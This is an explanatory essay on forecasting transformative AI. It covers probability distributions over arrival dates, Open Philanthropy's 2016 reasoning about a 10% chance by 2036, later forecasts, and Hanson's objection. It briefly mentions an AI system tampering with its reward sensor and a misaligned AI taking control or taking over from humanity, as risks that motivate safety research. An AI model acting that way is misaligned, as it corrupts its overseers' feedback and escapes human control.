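# Planning for transformative AI: why the chance of early arrival matters when the median forecast is later

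## What transformative AI is and how its arrival is forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, so governments, funders and researchers who want to prepare for it rely on forecasts. They tend to report a forecast as a single year, usually the median, which is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely.

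The median year alone leaves out the chance of earlier arrival, which may be what a planner most needs to know. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), put his median at about 2060 in *AI Timelines*. He also gave a more than 10% chance of arrival by 2036, which was only fifteen years away. Someone who hears only the median may wait a couple of decades to prepare, and on this forecast they would have a more than 10% chance of being too late. The case for planning now rests on that chance, so it does not require anybody to believe that early arrival is likely.

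### What counts as transformative

The definition comes from an earlier post. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as a rough, conceptual definition. Because it leaves a great deal of room for judgement, he added a more detailed one, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

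- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, where that technology ends up as the main driver of a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
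- A technology that is itself built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of a change on that scale.

Neither definition strictly implies the other. Karnofsky thought anything that met the detailed list would quite likely meet the historical comparison too, and he used the list to make his predictions.

Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood how large a change it describes, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar and usually refers to something much smaller. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the original industrial revolution is far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, the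 Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the later waves of industrial technology known as the second and third industrial revolutions.

Other writers use the word for smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's is ambiguous because it is unclear what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Another is broad enough to cover any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. They point out that people who call AI transformative may be making quite different claims. They may mean that it will permanently change one important area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war, that it will spread through the whole economy, as electricity did, or that it will change civilisation as the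 industrial revolution did, which is the sense used here. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider all such changes practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them, whatever its will, knowledge and resources.

### Neighbouring terms

Forecasters also publish dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and the automation of AI research, and readers can easily mistake these for forecasts of transformative AI.

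AGI usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, although forecasters' definitions vary a lot in wording. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be mostly a less restrictive term than either. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did while remaining poor at much else that people do. An AGI would very probably satisfy his description about jobs and wages. So on his detailed definition, transformative AI should generally arrive no later than AGI. On a stricter reading, which requires that the world has actually changed, AGI could come first and the transformation some years later.

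Superintelligence may arrive later still. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that the gap between genius-level AI and superintelligence in Bostrom's sense will be under two years, a 50% chance of under ten years, and a 75% chance of under fifty. Because this range is so wide, the date of one milestone is a poor guide to the date of the other.

Automating AI research could lead to transformative AI. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they might speed up their own improvement, and the faster progress might then transform the economy. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that there are reasons to expect this, but that others doubt the effects would be so dramatic. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters"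 (people with an unusually good record of prediction) to find out where they disagree. Until that disagreement is settled, anyone who uses a forecast date for automated AI research to predict when transformative AI will arrive also needs to forecast the effects of that automation.

### A timeline as a probability distribution

In this field, a *timeline* is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated threshold. The probabilities of all the possible dates, plus the probability that AI never reaches the threshold, add up to 100%.

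A timeline is most convenient to write as a cumulative curve, F(t), which gives the probability that transformative AI has arrived by the end of year t. The curve never falls, and it may never reach 100%. The table below shows an example forecast made at the end of 2026. Its numbers are invented and are not a prediction.

| By the end of | F(t) | Chance of arrival since the row above | The same, averaged per year | Hazard rate per year |
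|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 8% | 8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 2036 | 20% | 12% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 2046 | 38% | 18% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 2056 | 50% | 12% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 2076 | 65% | 15% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 2100 | 76% | 11% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The median date is the end of 2056, when F(t) reaches 50%. The 10th *percentile* is likewise the date when F(t) reaches 10%. It falls in 2032, because F(t) is 8% at the end of 2031 and then rises by more than two percentage points a year.

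An *80% interval* runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on either side. This forecaster's interval starts in 2032 and ends after 2100, at a date not given in the table. If the forecaster thinks the chance of "never" is more than 10%, there is no 90th percentile, so the interval has no upper end.

The *mode* is the most likely year. The table is too coarse to identify it exactly, but the yearly chance is highest between 2032 and 2036, so the mode very probably lies there, some twenty years before the median. Arrival in that particular year is still unlikely, since the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is only 20%.

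The *probability within a window* that opens after year a and closes at the end of year b is F(b) − F(a), the difference between two points on the curve. The chance of arrival is 20% in the next ten years and 38% in the next twenty, so the chance in the second ten years, 2037 to 2046, is 38% − 20% = 18%.

Finally, the *hazard rate* is the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before:

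h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)]

There is an 80% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2036, and an 18% chance that it will arrive between 2037 and 2046. If it has not arrived by the end of 2036, its chance of arriving in the next ten years is 18/80, or 22.5%, which is about 2.5% a year. This hazard rate falls more slowly than the yearly chance in the column beside it. Viewed from 2026, a year around 2050 has half the chance of a year around 2034, partly because transformative AI may already have arrived by 2050. A forecaster who reached 2047 without transformative AI, and had learned nothing else in the meantime, would put about 2.1% on the coming year.

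People do confuse the mode of a forecast with its median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the modal prediction of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, and that his median had already moved to 2028. Several newspapers later reported that he had pushed his forecast back. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some of them had compared the old mode with a new median. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. That is about three and a half years after the middle of 2027, his old modal year, but his median had moved by about two and a half years.

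Some of the articles used another number, the date the group's computer model gives when every input is set to its median. This date can differ significantly from the median date across many simulated runs.

### Why the threshold changes the date

Two forecasters may agree about the technology and still give dates decades apart because they are forecasting different events. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people who attended three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondents gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI systems would be able to automate 90% of the tasks that people then did for pay. They gave the same chance for 99% of tasks within 50 years.

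*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024)* reports an even wider gap, from a 2023 survey. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 when the question was about human-level performance on all tasks, and in 2116 when it was about all occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task ought to be able to do every occupation, and a 69-year gap between the two is hard to believe. Some of the difference presumably comes from the question's wording. The years for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037, so in this survey the wording affected the median far more than the early end of the forecast.

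Both surveys asked what would be feasible. This is a *capability threshold*, which AI crosses when some system can do a task, even if only in a laboratory. An *effects threshold* requires a change in the world, such as economic growth doubling or half of all workers losing their jobs. Years may pass between the two while firms reorganise, regulators decide what to permit and manufacturers build enough chips to run the systems widely. Karnofsky's detailed definition uses both kinds of threshold. Its description of jobs and wages concerns what systems could do, while its description of surveillance and weapons concerns what they have caused. Muehlhauser adds in a note that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full effects to show within the forecast period, only a decent chance that AI would by then have more or less locked them in. A forecast of transformative AI by 2036, in this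 sense, is therefore compatible with an economy that still looks fairly ordinary that year.

The choice of threshold depends on what the date is for. A finance ministry projecting tax revenue mostly cares about effects. Someone working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has to finish before a misaligned system is powerful enough to take control, which could happen before growth figures change. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, generalises from this second case and picks the point after which most existing plans would be disrupted. He describes it loosely as the point where AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

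This is vague, and the three conditions could come true years apart. A measurable threshold, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would be easier to score. But a planner who used it would still have to guess whether the real deadline falls before or after it, and would end up debating how hard the last 1% of jobs are to automate, which may have little to do with the deadline. The vaguer date seems better for planning, as long as nobody compares it directly with a forecast of something else.

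### Forecasts that assume arrival

Some published dates for transformative AI are conditional on its arriving at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives such dates for AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

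The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%), not 50%, and it does not reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. The 25% by 2039 likewise becomes about 20%. These are approximations, because each figure used is a median of many people's answers and the medians need not multiply exactly. Conditioning on arrival also makes the median earlier in the invented table, where the chance of arrival by 2100 is 76%. Given arrival by then, the median is 2046, when F(t) reaches 38%. This is ten years earlier than the unconditional median.

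A forecaster can also make assumptions about policy, for instance that no government will slow development. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is a real possibility should lower the forecast's probability of early arrival before using it to plan.

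## Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for acting on a 10% chance

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI one of its main priorities for the year, and Karnofsky explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036, and that this was enough for a funder to start work straight away, even though it could quite plausibly be more than a hundred years away.

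His argument has five steps:

1. Transformative AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.
2. It could do so much good or harm that the stakes are higher than in other causes, even after a funder cuts them by 90% to allow for the chance that it does not arrive in that time.
3. Very few people are working to reduce the risks.
4. Some useful work can start now, and it is more likely to prove relevant if transformative AI arrives early.
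5. Philanthropy often takes decades to pay off, so for a funder 20 years is soon.

He defended the forecast itself in a companion post, the same one in which he defined transformative AI.

### What the 10% meant

Karnofsky called the 10% estimate moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly, but not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would produce an estimate at least that high. He was highly confident that it would produce an estimate of at least 1%. An estimate is robust in this sense if much more work on the question would not move it far. A gambler might give 50% odds both to a fair coin landing heads and to one of two unfamiliar boxers winning a match, but further research would be likely to change only his estimate for the match.

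Both figures are minimums, and he gave no median. He wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the chance, and that trying might be futile. He still thought it right to act as though the 10% were fairly stable, partly because he had spent much of a year on the question and expected that improving the estimate meaningfully would take a lot more time.

### The evidence behind it

Muehlhauser had reviewed the published forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Most surveys had sampled enthusiasts for human-level AI, people who were not AI scientists, or whoever was at hand. The exception was a survey, published in 2014, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming no major disaster interrupted science. The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance,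 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. The mean answers were 2034, 2072 and 2168.

On either average, the date for a 10% chance fell within 20 years of 2016, and Karnofsky considered transformative AI mostly an easier threshold to meet. He still gave the survey little weight. He suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff, and that people who work on AI are unusually enthusiastic about it, which would make their dates too early. But they might also have extrapolated from past progress and overlooked the researchers and money then pouring into the field, which would make their dates too late. Muehlhauser also worried that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident. Consistent with this, the median forecast seemed to have slipped by about a year each year.

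Extrapolating trends helped even less. The usual method was to estimate how much computation a human brain does and then work out when a computer that matched it would be affordable. Some of the estimates Muehlhauser collected implied that such a computer was already available for about $3 an hour, and others put the date as late as 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle anyway. The trends mattered to Karnofsky mainly because they did not rule out early arrival. He would have thought about the question quite differently if they had clearly shown that computers were several decades short of matching the brain.

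He relied most on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all fairly junior researchers and close friends of his. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) With three other early-career researchers, they were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine.

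The length of this list mattered because people disagreed about how AI would progress. If every intellectual skill needs its own specialised method, human-level performance across many fields would take a very large number of discoveries, and 20 years would almost certainly be too short. If a few general methods can produce many skills, a handful of discoveries might be enough. Karnofsky considered the question open, but thought that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had recently provided some evidence for the second view. In a well-known image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Deep learning had also reduced errors in speech recognition, and in March 2016 it helped the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky saw a real possibility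 that deep learning and one to three more similarly general breakthroughs would be enough.

The advisers' list of problems did not look especially long, and many of them seemed likely to share solutions. None clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, which has several foreseeable steps that experiments and regulators will slow down. The advisers' estimates, taken together, came to 10% or more.

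A reader in 2016 could check very little of this. The advisers had not published their list, and it might have omitted many problems nobody had thought of. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders could not evaluate it unless they became experts themselves or found experts they trusted as much as he trusted his. To test his views, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside his circle for a conversation, seeking out sceptics, and 25 had agreed by the time of his second post. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but a few prominent researchers he suspected of scepticism declined to talk, and most of the others had not thought much about the risks. The conversations make it less likely that he had missed an objection that everyone in the field knew, but they only weakly support 10% over, say, 3%.

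Karnofsky also considered the complaint that AI researchers have always promised too much. Muehlhauser had reviewed the original predictions and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Karnofsky concluded that researchers probably are too enthusiastic about their own field and that he should discount their forecasts somewhat, but that one bad period was not much of a track record. He responded to the related complaint, that such an extreme claim needs extreme evidence, by noting that two comparable revolutions had already happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300.

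### From a 10% chance to a priority

Open Philanthropy chose causes by how important they were, how neglected they were and how much a funder could achieve. The 10% chance mainly affects importance. If work on AI risk matters only if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, a 10% chance of that divides the work's expected importance by ten. Other things being equal, AI risk is still a better choice than another cause if its stakes are more than ten times as large.

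Open Philanthropy was already willing to back long shots in its work on US policy, where it had discussed reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought the stakes of transformative AI were so much larger that they more than made up for the 10% chance. He didn't put a number on the difference, but stakes ten times as large would be enough to offset those odds, and that is a modest assumption if transformative AI is comparable to the industrial revolution.

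A funder who ignored transformative AI because a 10% chance was too low would also have had to ignore most other possible revolutions. Karnofsky listed several, including extremely cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and the ability to redesign the human body. He did not think most of them were much more likely than transformative AI in the next 20 years. The main exception was a severe pandemic, a risk Open Philanthropy already worked on.

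The field was also so small that a single large funder could make a considerable difference. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, lists two institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research grants.

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work so far ahead. He had put a lot of weight on the argument that transformative AI would use methods so different from today's that present research would probably be irrelevant. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that he had learned of technical problems that seemed worth working on regardless of when transformative AI arrived. For example, an AI system that learns to maximise a reward signal may do so by tampering with the sensor that reports the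 reward.

The other reason was the 10% chance itself. Methods have less time to change in 20 years than in 80, so transformative AI is more likely to resemble the systems researchers can already study if it arrives early. Research on today's systems may be worthless if arrival is a century away, but that does not much reduce its value if arrival is close. A funder who averages the relevance of present research over all possible dates will miss this. Developments since 2016 have supported this part of the argument, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks.

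Karnofsky thought that a philanthropist should treat a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years as urgent, even though most people would not call something with those odds urgent. His reason was that much of the good philanthropy does comes from slowly building up organisations and fields of research. A funder may have to pay to train researchers who do their best work ten or fifteen years later. If it waits until arrival looks likely, there will be no researchers or organisations ready for it to fund.

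He also said that if the chance of arrival within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have thought AI risk important enough to be one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but would not have given it such a high priority that year. The 10% forecast therefore affected how much attention the organisation gave AI, and how soon, but not whether it worked on AI at all.

### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky had previously argued against donating on the basis of arguments that resemble *Pascal's mugging*, and he had criticized work on AI risk in particular on these grounds. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep increasing the promised reward until even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is honest seems, on paper, to be worth a wallet. Almost everybody thinks handing it over would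 be a mistake, so there must be something wrong with a rule that lets a big enough stake justify acting on any probability, however small.

In the equivalent argument about AI, someone who knows little about the field can't be sure the chance is below 1%, so they treat it as 1% and conclude that the stakes are high enough to justify acting. Karnofsky still rejected this argument in 2016. He wrote that being unable to prove that a probability is very low does not show that it is reasonably high.

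He thought his case was different because he had investigated the question from every angle he could find, and he could have ended up with a much lower number if the advisers' list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if their estimates had been lower. He also thought 10% was large enough for him to tell apart from smaller probabilities. For example, he put the chance of meat from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less, although someone who had looked into neither question might think the two forecasts about equally likely. He believed it would take at least another six to twelve months of work to bring his estimate below 10%.

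This seems right about the date of arrival. A 10% chance is not tiny, and he did not get it by looking at the size of the stakes. He comes close to the reasoning he rejects when he writes that he knows of no solid justification for a figure below 10%. By his own account, no figure had a solid basis, so a sceptic could say the same about figures above 10%. He would have to answer that the advisers' judgement favoured the higher number, which is the part of his evidence that readers could not check.

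A more serious difficulty is that 10% is the chance that transformative AI arrives, not the chance that a grant does any good. A grant can prevent a catastrophe only if transformative AI arrives, it would cause a catastrophe that nobody else would prevent, and research can prevent it. Karnofsky's rough impression was that catastrophic accidents were not very likely overall, since people would take precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe that nobody else would prevent is 5% if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and that the whole field of research has a 20% chance of preventing it. Then the field's chance of preventing one in those 20 years is 10% × 5% × 20%, or one in a thousand. A funder that supplies a twentieth of the effort might claim a one in 20,000 chance.

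That number is much smaller than 10%, and Karnofsky had studied the other factors less than the date. The case still does not look like a mugging. The mugger's offer is absurd because he can make the reward as big as he likes without giving any more evidence for it, whereas a funder can investigate each factor separately and stop if one is negligible. The final figure is small partly because each funder is a small part of a larger effort, as is someone who votes or contributes to a flood barrier. The distinction therefore still holds, but defending it requires defending every factor, and in 2016 Karnofsky fully defended only the first.

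### What Open Philanthropy committed

Karnofsky described the decision as a larger bet than Open Philanthropy was making that year on its other focus areas, more in senior staff time than in money. He was not sure he would find any very large grants to make in 2016, and he warned that it could be a long time before the organisation recommended large amounts. Open Philanthropy had already co-funded a round of research grants in 2015 with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that distributed Musk's $10 million to researchers. Karnofsky planned further grants to existing groups, support for policy analysis and for academic research on technical problems, and fellowships to bring more people into the field.

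Staff time was harder to spare than money, because Open Philanthropy had more money than it had people to spend it well. Holden Karnofsky therefore normally preferred causes where good grants were ready to make. AI risk had few such grants, but he chose it anyway, hoping that a year of attention from senior staff would lead to better ones later. He promised a formal review after about a year.

He also thought careless work could do harm. Publicity about AI risk might lead to exaggerated news stories and premature regulation, and might turn AI researchers against the subject. A 10% chance of early arrival doesn't remove these risks, so he had reason to start with conversations and research, which do less damage if they are mistaken, and to prefer projects that would be useful in many futures.

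The commitment continued after 2016. In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge, reported that the area was still taking up a lot of senior staff time. In 2024 Open Philanthropy staff listed the 2016 forecast among the reasons the organisation had started funding this work. They summarised it as a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and left out the weaker, safer claim of at least 1%. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has a programme called Navigating Transformative AI, which a staff member describes in *A personal letter on transformative AI*.

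### Later forecasts for 2036

Open Philanthropy returned to the question in 2020, when its analyst Ajeya Cotra released a long report on how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody would be able to afford it. She could not measure the computation needed, so she estimated it from several biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she divided her probability among these anchors and reserved 10% in case all of them were far too low.

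Cotra, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, restated her 2020 results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By 2022 she had raised the chance by 2036 to about 35% and brought the median forward to about 2040. Her most important reason was that she now thought automating most of the work of AI research, rather than science in general, would be enough to make AI transformative. She expected this to speed up AI progress so much that AI would soon automate the rest of science too. Part of the change therefore came from a lower threshold for transformative AI rather than from faster progress than she had expected.

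Karnofsky published his forecast in 2021, between Cotra's two. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, 50% by about 2060, and about two thirds by 2100. He explains in Cold Takes' *Are we trending toward transformative AI?* that he was now thinking mainly of AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This is close to the first description in his 2016 definition. He drew on Cotra's report, a survey of AI researchers that implied about 20% by 2036, and an estimate of 8% from his colleague Tom Davidson.

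| Forecast | Years left until 2036 | Chance by 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | 20 | at least 10% | not given |
| Cotra, 2020 | 16 | about 15% | about 2050 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 15 | more than 10% | about 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 14 | about 35% | about 2040 |

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI moved ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022, and her probability that it would arrive by 2036 more than doubled. The second change matters more to someone deciding how much to spend before 2036.

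Karnofsky's later forecast is stronger than his earlier one, although both use a figure of 10%. If the chance of arrival had been equal in every year, a 10% chance over 20 years would have fallen to a little under 8% after five years without arrival. He instead put more than 10% on the 15 years that remained. Both figures are minimums, so it is hard to tell how much his view had changed.

By 2021 Karnofsky was also answering the objection that it was too early to act. He expected many people to want to wait until hundreds of experts had studied the subject and reached a consensus, as they have on climate change. He agreed that the discussion was too small and too insular, but no such field of experts existed, and transformative AI might arrive before one did. He asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not yet exist. He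 thought it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the science before trying to cut emissions. He and his colleagues had published their technical reports and paid outside experts to review most of them, partly in the hope that someone would find a fatal flaw, but he thought nobody had.

More recent critics have complained that Open Philanthropy's forecasts were too late. Yudkowsky (2025), a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the organisation had bad timelines and that these determined what it funded. His main example is Cotra's median, which in 2020 was 30 years away. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* is kinder to her report, crediting it with foreseeing the current AI boom, but agrees that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. (Not everybody has moved so far. The Forecasting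 Research Institute's median expert still gave 2050 in June 2026, assuming that AGI arrives this century.)

Open Philanthropy may not have had an official timeline to get wrong. Cotra (2020) warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her conclusions did not yet represent its institutional view, and in 2024 Open Philanthropy staff wrote that it had no such view on AI. Karnofsky's reason for funding the work had not depended on a median forecast either. But Yudkowsky's complaint seems partly fair when applied to how much Open Philanthropy spent and how quickly. A 10% or 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was enough to justify starting, but a funder who had put the chance at 35% in 2020 would presumably have tried to move faster.

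More than half of the original 20 years have passed without transformative AI. This is very weak evidence against the forecast, which allowed up to a 90% chance of no arrival in the whole period. How much of the 10% remains depends on how it was spread over the years. If it was spread evenly, the chance of arrival in the second ten years is about 5%, but if nearly all of it fell in those years, the chance is still close to 10%. Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that he confidently expected no human-level AI within ten years. But his 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, which left a 30% chance of a date outside it, presumably including some chance of an earlier one.

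Both calculations assume that the only new evidence since 2016 is that transformative AI has not arrived yet. Cotra raised her estimate to 35% six years into the 20-year period.

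## What a median leaves out

Two people can agree that transformative AI is as likely as not to arrive within 20 years and still disagree about the next five. One may put the chance of arrival within five years at about one in six, and the other at less than one in 10,000. Their forecasts have different shapes because they have different beliefs about how AI progresses.

### Three forecasts with the same median

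Suppose three forecasters all put the median 20 years from now. F(t) is now the chance of arrival within t years, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve (a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below x. Their forecasts are:

- Constant hazard rate: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20)
- Lognormal with σ = 1: F(t) = Φ(ln(t/20) / σ)
- Normal with a standard deviation of 4 years: F(t) = Φ((t − 20) / 4)

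| | Constant hazard rate | Lognormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 5 years | 16% | 8% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 10 years | 29% | 24% | 0.6% |
| Chance within 15 years | 41% | 39% | 11% |
| Chance within 20 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance within 40 years | 75% | 76% | almost 100% |
| 80% interval, in years from now | 3 to 66 | 6 to 72 | 15 to 25 |
| Years left to the median if ten years pass without arrival | 20 | 17 | 10 |

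The forecaster with a constant hazard rate gives transformative AI the same chance, about 3.4%, in every year that begins without it. This forecast makes sense if the technology depends on a single missing idea that somebody might have at any time, and if nothing researchers have done so far shows whether that will be soon. Oddly, she learns nothing from waiting, so after ten years without arrival, her median is still 20 years away.

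Tom Davidson, whose 8% estimate Karnofsky drew on, used a version of this model in which the forecaster does learn. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treated each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. Every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. If it starts at 1 in 300, his central assumption for this version, it becomes 1 in (300 + n) after n failures. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the estimate was 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 works out at 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. The median on the same assumptions is 363 years away, in the twenty-fourth century. (Davidson's 8% is higher mainly because he also counted trials by the growth in researchers' work and in computation, both of which he expected to rise quickly.)

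The lognormal forecaster is uncertain by a factor, so she gives a 24% chance to arrival in less than half the median time and the same chance to arrival in more than double it. Someone who divides the remaining work by the speed of progress, and is unsure of both, would naturally make this forecast. Her hazard rate starts near zero, because she doubts that anyone could finish the work next year, then rises for about twelve years and slowly declines. Her most likely arrival time is only about seven years away.

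A forecaster who uses a normal distribution for the arrival of transformative AI has to believe that she knows roughly how much work remains and how fast it will go. She is like an engineer who knows how long a tunnel has to be and how many metres the crew digs in a week on average. Some weeks go better than others, but over 20 years the differences mostly cancel out.

Someone who cannot decide between the three forecasts might weight them equally. Her median is still 20 years away, but her chance of arrival is 8% within five years and 18% within ten. To get the five-year chance below 1% while still weighting the other two equally, she would have to be more than 90% sure that the normal forecast was right. So anyone who ignores the next five years because the median is 20 years away is making a rather confident claim about how AI progresses.

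### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson is willing to make a claim of this kind. In September 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He said in the interview, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that most people who worry about AI would accept a distant median or mean, and that they were concerned instead about the chance of "an early surprise". He thought this chance depended on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning whether it comes in a few large jumps or many small steps. (His larger aim was to persuade people to leave most of the work on AI risk until later.)

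Hanson began with the lumpiest case, in which human-level AI arrives in a single jump. If the mean wait is two centuries and the chance of arrival is the same every year, that chance is 1 in 200. He agreed that half a percent next year would be high enough to justify doing something. The median is about 139 years away, since 0.995^139 is roughly one half, but the chance of arrival within a decade is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. Within 20 years it is 9.5%, close to the figure that Open Philanthropy acted on in 2016.

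Hanson thought this calculation made the chance of early arrival much too high. If human-level AI requires many small advances, they will not all happen next year. Some will take longer than expected and others will take less time, so the total time will be close to its average, perhaps within 10%.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose that AI needs several equal steps in sequence, each with a constant hazard rate, and that the mean total wait is still 200 years. With one step, the chance of finishing within ten years is 4.9%. With two steps it is about 0.5%, and with three about 0.05%. The standard deviation is 200/√n years for n steps, so Hanson's margin of 10% corresponds to about a hundred steps, which makes arrival within a decade practically impossible. Hanson doesn't need to assume very smooth progress, because requiring two jumps instead of one already removes nine tenths of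 the chance of arrival within ten years.

### How lumpy innovation has been

Hanson's most concrete evidence came from academic citations. If a few enormous discoveries accounted for most research progress, he would expect the papers announcing them to receive most citations. But he said that the most cited papers receive a relatively small share of the total, and that the pattern is the same in every field.

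In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) divided each paper's citations by the average for its field. The distributions for different fields then nearly coincided, along a lognormal curve with a variance of 1.3. On such a curve, the top 1% of papers get about 12% of all citations and the top 10% get about 44%, so citations are far from equal, but no handful of papers dominates. However, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) ran a larger check in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* and found that quite a few fields did not fit this pattern.

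He also cited the wider literature on innovation, which attributes most progress to many small improvements and a minority to big ones. The best locomotives, for example, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the largest jumps making up a small fraction of the total improvement. Big ideas usually need many smaller ones before they work well, so their effects are spread out over time. AI had already been through several booms, each with demonstrations that amazed people. He accepted that AlphaGo's victory was a jump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

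The citation evidence is limited because citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, which may have little to do with how suddenly a goal is reached. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that mathematics and engineering have the same citation patterns as other fields and have still produced surprises. The Poincaré conjecture went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Most people did not know that powered flight was close until the Wright brothers had flown.

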